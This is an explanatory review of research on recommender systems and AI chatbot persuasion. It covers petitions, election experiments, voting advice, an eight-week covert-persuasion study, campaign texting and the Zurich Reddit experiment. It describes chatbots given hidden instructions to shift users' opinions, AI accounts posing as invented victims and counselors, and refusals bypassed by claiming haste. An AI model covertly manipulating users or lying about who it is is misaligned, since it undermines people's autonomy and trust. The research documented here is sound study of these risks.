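Later field experiments found that recommendations can make consumption either more or less diverse. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran one at a large North American retailer and found that recommendations based on other customers' behavior concentrated sales. Niche products sold more, but popular ones gained even more, so niche products lost market share. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, personalized recommendations made overall sales more diverse, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*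 (2024). The survey also describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in which personalization made podcast listening more diverse across the platform, even though each listener's own choices became narrower. This is the reverse of the thriller example, and it can happen when listeners settle into different niches.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies used different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none. Wayfair compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular products, which concentrates sales almost by design. Without personal data, Alibaba's system recommended a narrower range of products, and small niche merchants lost the most. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's personalized recommendations with a popularity list would make viewing less diverse, and that targeting most benefits moderately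 popular titles, rather than hits or very obscure ones. A personalized recommender could therefore make sales more concentrated than they would be with no recommendations, but less concentrated than if everyone were shown the best-sellers.

### Visible popularity and luck

Even a simple best-seller list can affect which products sell best. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

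The same songs did not win in every world, so popularity depended on more than the songs themselves. Showing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but luck had a large effect on the rest. A few early downloads attracted more listeners, some of whom downloaded the song too.

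Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. This is one of the simplest ranking algorithms, and it used no information about the individual listener. A printed music chart also ranks songs by popularity, but a website can update its chart after every download and show it to people while they are choosing a song.

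## Political action: petitions, voting intentions and advice to voters

Someone who changes her mind about rent caps may never act on it, perhaps because she doesn't get around to voting or cares too little to fill in a form. Most experiments on political persuasion measure only survey answers, so there is much less evidence on whether chatbots change what people do.

### Petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions together in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In each, they assigned every participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. About 80% of participants then talked with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest discussed a harmless topic, such as recycling, with an AI model. To sign, people had to enter their details on a separate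 website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

Conversations of about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in a September 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in a March 2026 experiment. The March experiment used some newer models, different instructions and two new petitions, so it isn't clear why its effect was larger.

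Actions that took money or effort changed less. In September, participants gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also earn the sponsor money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks. Without the child poverty petition, the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test human persuaders on petitions, although AI raised more money than professional canvassers in the Save the Children contest. They reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the earlier experiments varied a great deal, and people in the new study signed within minutes of a conversation they had been paid to have.

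### Why changing opinions and getting signatures differ

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a chatbot's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing in either of two experiments. The September experiment tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the average effects on support and signing was 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the March experiment, it was 0.18.

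With so few versions to compare, a real correlation could easily go undetected. A correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant across 15 versions, and about 0.71 across eight. The margin of error puts the upper limit at roughly 0.55 for the September correlation and 0.79 for the March one. Only about 430 people talked with each of the 15 versions, so each estimate of the effect on signing could be off by several points by chance, which tends to hide any correlation. The results make a very close link unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

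Comparing instructions gives better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. In September, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In March, giving information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points.

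Across versions, participants' ratings of how much they had learned also correlated strongly with opinion change (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but only weakly with petition signing (−0.15 and −0.16). So 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other were enough to reveal a very strong correlation where one existed.

Letting the model choose among all the techniques increased signatures the most, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act came next, at 21.2 points, followed by asking for a series of increasingly specific commitments, at 20.6. These effects are similar, so the choice of technique seems to matter less for signatures than for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign's main difficulty would be getting people to talk to the chatbot at all.

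Political scientists distinguish persuading people, which changes what they want, from mobilizing them, which gets them to act on what they already want. Suppose 40 out of 100 people support a petition and 60 oppose it. One chatbot might persuade the opponents enough to raise their support from 20 to 35 on a 0–100 scale. Average support across all 100 people would rise by nine points, but the opponents would still be against the petition and probably wouldn't sign it. Another chatbot might get 15 of the supporters to sign without changing anyone's opinion.

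The petition results fit this distinction. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that this didn't explain the pattern.

Studies that measure only opinions can therefore miss much of a chatbot's political effect, especially on people who agree with a cause but have done nothing about it. Opinions may still affect action. The people who signed were mostly acting on opinions they already had, and someone whose view has just changed may act on it months later, after the experiment has ended.

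### Presidential and parliamentary candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its case to what each person cared about. Unlike the people in the petition experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

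The conversations increased support for the candidate the chatbot favored by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. About a third of this increase, one point or less, remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive with people who initially opposed the candidate, and when they discussed policies rather than personality.

In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and opinions moved by more than 10 points. Kalla and Broockman found the same contrast between candidates and ballot measures in ordinary campaigning.

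Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the opponent's:

| Country | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in stated votes, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
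| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These are stated intentions, and the experiments did not record how anyone voted. American public records show who turned out, and a large experiment on Facebook used them to measure turnout. But ballots are secret, so researchers can only learn whom people chose by asking them or looking at the results for whole areas.

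The table also compares two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates, which makes the effect of each look larger than it would in a comparison with no chatbot. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, they found that the Harris chatbot had moved them 2.1 points towards Harris and the Trump chatbot had moved them 1.4 points towards Trump.

That is still more than the 0.7 points Coppock and colleagues measured for campaign ads in 2016. Vargiu and Nai conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from advertising, which seems too strong for the American candidates. Two of the comparisons differ in method, since the ad experiments used a placebo group and these figures compare the same people before and after. Three rounds of messages also require much more attention than an ad. The claim is easier to defend for Canada and Poland,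 where the chatbots changed stated voting intentions much more.

The American experiment also found signs of mobilization. Harris and Trump supporters who talked with their own side's chatbot rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked with the other side's. The effect was small partly because most supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among those who had given a lower figure, the effect was 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 for Trump supporters.

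The Canadian evidence on turnout is weaker. Neither chatbot made its candidate's supporters as a whole detectably more likely to vote. Carney supporters who had been less than certain to vote became 5.4 points more likely to do so after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who had been completely certain became 1.2 points less likely. But this pattern could appear without any persuasion, because people who start at 100% can only go down, and people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a higher one the next time.

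Facts seem to help chatbots shift some stated votes, though less consistently than they help shift opinions on policy. When the researchers told the Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no detectable difference to the Carney chatbot's gain, or to the effect on stated votes in Poland.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai attribute this difference to imbalances in what the models "know". These chatbots still persuaded people. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre, the Conservative leader, gained about as many stated votes as the one for Carney, a Liberal. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more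 compelling than truth", which fits the results on policy issues.

### People who ask for advice

A chatbot may also advise a voter when no one has told it to favor a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a liberal Democrat who was torn between two candidates for mayor of Los Angeles: the incumbent, Karen Bass, and a City Council member, Nithya Raman. She wanted to help keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the primary, and Claude advised her to vote for Bass. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced. The advice was tactical, since Taylor already knew what result she wanted, but it still favored one of the two candidates she was considering.

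Surveys give different estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information, largely because their questions differ. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% said they had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in October said they were using chatbots for information about the election. Pew's question did not cover people who only planned to use them.

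Among the 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That 40% is about 3% of all U.S. adults.

Elections are also a small part of people's political conversations with chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed real conversations about politics and government, and found that users sought information or help with writing or documents in 89.5% of their messages. Many of these messages were about matters such as taxes, courts and public services. If chatbots influence these users politically, they probably do so more through the facts and framing in ordinary answers than through advice on voting.

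### Tests of the advice

The Netherlands has many parties, and voters can use online aids that compare their answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. Before the general election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two of these aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to the authority's announcement, *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

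DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, some smaller parties almost never came up, even when the test voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. A center-right voter could therefore describe her views accurately and still be advised to vote for the far right. The authority said the bias was not deliberate but warned that it is hard to verify how chatbots arrive at their advice (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

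The test shows that the advice was unreliable, but not how many people followed it. Many Dutch voters say they are unlikely to ask AI for political advice, including 84.2% of people aged 55 or older in a survey that AlgoSoc describes.

American chatbots often refuse to recommend candidates, but users can easily get around these refusals. NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that all five refused at first. NPR overcame most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent.

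OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to get these answers and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic found requests for advice on how to vote in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September. The lists may also have had little influence, because they followed the preferences NPR had supplied. The liberal and the conservative would have got much the same recommendations from party labels.

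### Wrong information about voting

A chatbot can also change what someone does without changing her opinions, for example by giving her the wrong deadline for registering to vote. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in November that chatbots were getting such facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

The main evidence comes from a study of seven AI services by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), titled *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers asked the services common election questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote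 on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface, but the nonprofit told NPR that its own comparison with the web version gave similar results. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

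Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. The same study found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers to all its election questions. A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two studies used different questions, different sets of chatbots and probably different standards for what counts as an error.

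These studies count wrong answers, so they don't show how many people missed a chance to vote because of them. Someone who checks an official website would catch a wrong date, but in tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that campaigns and political influence operations were writing material for chatbots to repeat. Campaign websites seem to be a minor source for chatbots so far, making up 4.6% of the citations in the seven-service study.

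### Political knowledge

Advice from a chatbot could also help people vote for what they already want, if it teaches them what the parties stand for. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a voting aid with a built-in chatbot that could explain difficult terms and answer questions. Participants mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape, with a median rating of 5 out of 7.

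This is weak evidence that they learned anything, because people rated their own progress. Those who used chatbots daily had 2.42 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than those who rarely or never used them, and people with a positive attitude to AI also reported learning more. They may have been better at getting useful answers or just more enthusiastic. In the petition experiments, people's ratings of how much they had learned were also closely correlated with how far a chatbot had moved their opinions, but this does not show whether the information was true.

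*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) separated changes in people's political knowledge from changes in their confidence that they understood the subject. A voter who becomes more confident without learning much may be less likely to check what a chatbot told her. The study concluded that the quality of the chatbot's explanations mattered less than how actively people engaged with them and how capable they felt of understanding politics. If so, the people who most need help with an election may learn the least from a chatbot.

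## Everyday use: why effects are smaller outside experiments

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, the researchers made sure that the conversation happened. They chose the topic, paid people to discuss it and usually measured their opinions within minutes. Outside an experiment, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and the effect has to last until they vote or buy something. The average effect on a population is therefore roughly a product of three things:

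average effect = share of people exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts

If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, but only 5% of people ever have it and 40% of the effect lasts, the average lasting effect across the whole population is 0.2 points.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best measurement of this gap comes from Velez and colleagues' test of a covertly persuasive chatbot. They built an AI assistant with web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled could provide a document in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. For the first four weeks, they did paid tasks with the new assistant, such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

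In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It could add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. In the final survey, after eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

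Universal basic income (UBI) should have been an easy topic on which to change people's opinions. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work.

| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinions of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | about 0 to 0.069 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
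| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The last row counts people who changed sides, treating their survey answers as votes on an imaginary ballot measure. The covert effect on this outcome could easily be zero, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The 0.034 SD effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which covers only movement in the intended direction.

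Many people never saw the argument. The researchers had expected the assistant to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The researchers estimated that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. They were also paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

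### How much of the gap exposure explains

If the covert assistant affected only the 60% who met the topic, its average effect on them was:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Missing exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert assistant and the overt conversation, which had 10.6 times the effect. Only 60% of people given the covert assistant were exposed. If that had been the only problem, the covert effect would have been 0.22 SD instead of 0.034 SD. Adjusted for exposure, the covert effect is about 0.057 SD, a sixth of the overt effect. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.069 SD, works out at only 0.115 SD per exposed person, about a third of the overt effect.

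Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted only people who got the intended argument. The assistant sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly taking its assigned side. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who got the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives the larger figure.

Weak exposure probably explains much of the rest. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. People who encountered the topic did so in nearly four conversations on average, so over eight weeks they read roughly as many words about UBI as the overt group read in a few minutes. But those words came in short asides, often weeks apart, and only about half of the conversations clearly argued for the intended side. Nobody in the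 covert group had to defend an opinion or had an objection answered.

The covert persuasion also had more time to wear off. Many people in the covert group had last read about UBI weeks before the final survey, while the overt group answered immediately after their conversation. Among those who had a conversation suited to UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. Who had such a conversation wasn't randomized, so this figure is only suggestive. The researchers didn't survey the overt group again, but if the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still more than twice the covert effect per exposed person.

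A comparison between people who started out for and against UBI also suggests that the effects were small because the dose was low. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 SD versus 0.22), so supporters were not harder to persuade. Yet the covert assistant moved supporters by only 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 (the match with the figure per exposed person above is a coincidence). Arguments against UBI were harder for the assistant to insert than arguments for it, so supporters received fewer of them.

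Velez and colleagues point out that hearing more of the covert argument didn't seem to move opinions further. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one extra conversation would add only about 0.03 SD, which the study was too small to detect reliably.

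The models could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional advanced model.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even this restrained version increased users' sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them by 0.13 SD, compared with 1.55 SD for the overt chatbot. It also reduced their willingness to keep using the assistant by 0.11 SD. Their use didn't fall detectably during the study, so a loss of business is still a prediction.

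The study covers one issue and one cautious set of instructions, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. People outside a study have less reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, a company trying to persuade users about abortion or a presidential candidate would face firmer opinions and have fewer chances to raise the subject. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work topics.

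### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

A campaign can raise a topic itself, but it still has to get people to reply. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that a growing number of campaigns used language models to text voters during the 2026 US midterms. Javaid (2026) explains in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a staff member usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. The companies selling these systems recommend a short opening, such as an introduction and a question.

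Few voters respond when political campaigns use AI to contact them. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites a campaign that got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor sent AI-powered texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%.

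The industry's own figures can sound better. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that specializes in AI texting, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if people received several texts each, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations. Of the people who responded, 10% to 20% exchanged ten or more texts.

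These rates limit what even a very persuasive chatbot could do. Before the 2024 election, conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot moved stated votes by 2.1 percentage points. If each of the 10,000 replies in Wisconsin had led to an equally effective conversation, Taylor would have gained about 210 votes. With an effect of 10 points, close to the largest in the Canadian experiment, she would have gained 1,000, or 0.09% of the people who received a text. Neither gain would have changed the result, because she won easily.

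This calculation could be wrong in either direction. People who choose to reply to a campaign may be easier to persuade than paid participants, or they may already support the candidate. An unanswered text might also have some effect, though Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a small one for ordinary political texts. None of the campaigns' figures include a control group, so they measure exposure rather than persuasion.

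The chatbots may still be a good investment despite low reply rates. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a campaign that gets half as many conversations as it expected would pay about twice as much per persuaded voter, which would wipe out the saving.

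### Covert influence operations

Governments can also seek people's attention by using fake accounts to post as often as they like on platforms people already use. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT for this, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian ones. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make up for the lack of real replies.

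Tadepalli calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective. That is fair for the five operations, but they used 2024 models, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An operation that real people quote and share may be harder to distinguish from ordinary political argument. The scale also measures reach, so a low score shows that few people saw the posts but doesn't show how persuasive they were to those who did.

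Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found posting against export controls on AI chips. He doubts that a one-line post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but nobody measured opinions in this case. Many similar posts could also make a view look more popular than it is, even if no single post is convincing.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

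One field experiment found a large effect. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. By this measure, the AI accounts did better than about 98% of real users, according to Linch's article for the research group Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026).

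OpenAI had run a similar test without posting anything on the forum. It had GPT-4o write arguments like those on the forum and paid people to rate them against human ones, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. GPT-4o therefore seems to have done better on the real forum than in the artificial test, although the forum result measured credit from the person who started the discussion and the test measured paid raters' opinions of the arguments.

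The Zurich result is weaker evidence of AI's advantage than the percentile suggests. Most Reddit commenters are not trying hard to win the argument, and many write a couple of sentences and leave, while researchers running accounts for a study can produce a careful reply every time. The accounts also posed as people with invented histories, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A comment can persuade readers because they believe its author lived through something, and a human who told the same lie might do just as well. To isolate what the AI added, the researchers would have had to randomly assign discussions to AI and human writers with the same freedom to invent a past.

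Publicly crediting a comment is an imperfect measure of persuasion. It takes only a short reply saying what changed, people may do it partly out of politeness, and it doesn't show whether they still hold the new opinion a month later. Outsiders also can't check the analysis. After the experiment became public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the draft abstract disappeared from the internet, and the university said the researchers would not publish the findings.

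The ethical objections are more serious. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, so they couldn't refuse or withdraw. Some may have told a supposed trauma counselor or fellow victim things they wouldn't have told a research team. Velez and colleagues also hid their assistant's aim, but their participants had consented to the study and knew they might see persuasive information.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. This is a good reason to think consent rules keep researchers from seeing how persuasive a dishonest system could be. But the forum still isn't a typical setting, because people who post there have asked strangers to change their minds and will read long replies. The experiment therefore avoided the problem of getting people's attention almost as completely as experiments that pay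 participants.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all doubt that the experiments predict what AI persuasion will do in the world. Simon thinks persuading someone is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder. Tadepalli agrees and adds that persuasion itself is easier in the experiments, where AI can write long, coherent paragraphs for an audience that trusts it by default. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and creating popular ideas. By that standard, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between a median human and a median professional.

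This guess is compatible with AI having beaten debaters and canvassers in text conversations. Those experiments tested only arguing, but a typical salesperson also has to find customers and get them to listen. Much of the apparent disagreement is about how many of these jobs people count as "persuasion".

Good evidence supports Simon's argument. In the eight-week experiment, 40% of people never encountered the topic, and about 99% of Wisconsin voters ignored the chatbot. But attention can't fully explain the smaller effects, because the covert argument had only about a sixth of the overt effect even on people who encountered it. Limited attention and weaker effects are connected, because many people will read one sentence about UBI while they plan a budget, but very few will volunteer for ten minutes of debate about it.

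Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part in experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because participants usually sign up for the money, and the conspiracy experiments changed the minds of people who had said they believed the theories.

Human persuaders also lose much of their effect outside experiments, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. People shut the door on canvassers and delete ordinary campaign texts, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact before general elections had an average effect close to zero. So a small effect in the field doesn't show that AI is worse than people at persuading voters. To compare the two, a campaign would need to randomly assign some voters to human texters and others to a chatbot, then survey everyone it had tried to reach.

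Tadepalli's argument from the midterm results is the weakest part of the case. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Nobody knows how large the polling error would have been without the ads. If the ads gained Republicans half a point and pollsters would otherwise have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points, the result would be the same four-point miss that Tadepalli takes as evidence of no effect. Any voters whom the ads persuaded before the last polls would also have shown up in those polls, so they wouldn't have made the election result differ from them.

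The comparison also mostly tests ads made with AI, while the large effects in experiments came from conversations. Campaigns had far too few conversations for their effect to show in election results. If the Wisconsin estimate is roughly right, even a very effective texting operation would move the people it contacted by less than a tenth of a point, which polls with errors of four points couldn't detect. The midterms are evidence against a huge effect, such as a late ten-point swing to whichever side used more AI, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

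People who are more worried can reply that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already have their users' attention, so a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't have to text them. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, although only 0.51% were about elections or voting. The eight-week experiment tested this kind of access directly and found a small effect, but its participants had known the assistant for only a month. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among those who trusted it beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

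A relationship with an assistant that lasts for years might have a larger effect. The weekly surveys showed no sign of opinions moving further over the eight weeks, but a few short mentions of UBI are a poor test of what daily conversations could do over a decade. Switching on X's feed algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 SD in about seven weeks of everyday use, so effects outside the laboratory aren't always small. One likely reason is that a feed can show political posts every time someone opens it, while a helpful assistant would seem odd if it kept bringing up politics.

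Velez and colleagues point out that small effects also matter in close elections. If a third of voters used the same assistant and it moved 1% of them to vote yes on a ballot measure, the yes vote would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which could decide a very close vote. The company would need to make only one change to the assistant's instructions. But the 1% is an uncertain estimate from an issue on which votes are easy to sway, and the effect on a well-known candidate would probably be smaller.

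Effective covert persuasion may also be happening unnoticed, but that possibility isn't evidence that it is. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could detect a company doing this by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for new political slants, as users did by accident with Grok. This would work less well if the chatbot slanted its answers only for certain people, much as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot misbehaved only with susceptible users.

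AI models are also improving quickly. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI's ability to manipulate people is now within the human range but could soon far exceed it. Better arguments would have more effect on people who are already in a conversation, but little on the 99% who don't reply to a text, unless stronger models also become better at getting people to talk to them. That ability would undermine Simon's argument, and experiments that pay people to start the conversation can't measure it.

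## Groups: how influence spreads from person to person

If a chatbot moves each of its users by one point on average, a country where everyone used it might move by much more or much less. A woman who changes her mind about rent caps may talk to her brother, who has never used the chatbot. One model may also push millions of people in the same direction, while a rival model pushes many of them back. People can also copy a machine directly. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency market where human traders followed a bot's purchases with their own.

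The effects of rival AI systems don't necessarily cancel out, even if the systems are equally persuasive. Suppose one chatbot moves half the population 5 points toward rent caps and another moves the other half 5 points away from them. Average opinion stays the same, but two halves that used to agree are now 10 points apart. For the effects to cancel out fully, both chatbots would have to reach the same people.

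### Friends in the Facebook turnout experiment

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) tested this kind of spread on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. They randomly divided adult users into three groups. About 60 million saw a banner that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the banner without the faces, and 613,000 saw no banner.

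The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the banner with faces than among those who saw no banner. The version without faces had no detectable effect, so the banner seems to have worked mainly by showing people what their friends had done.

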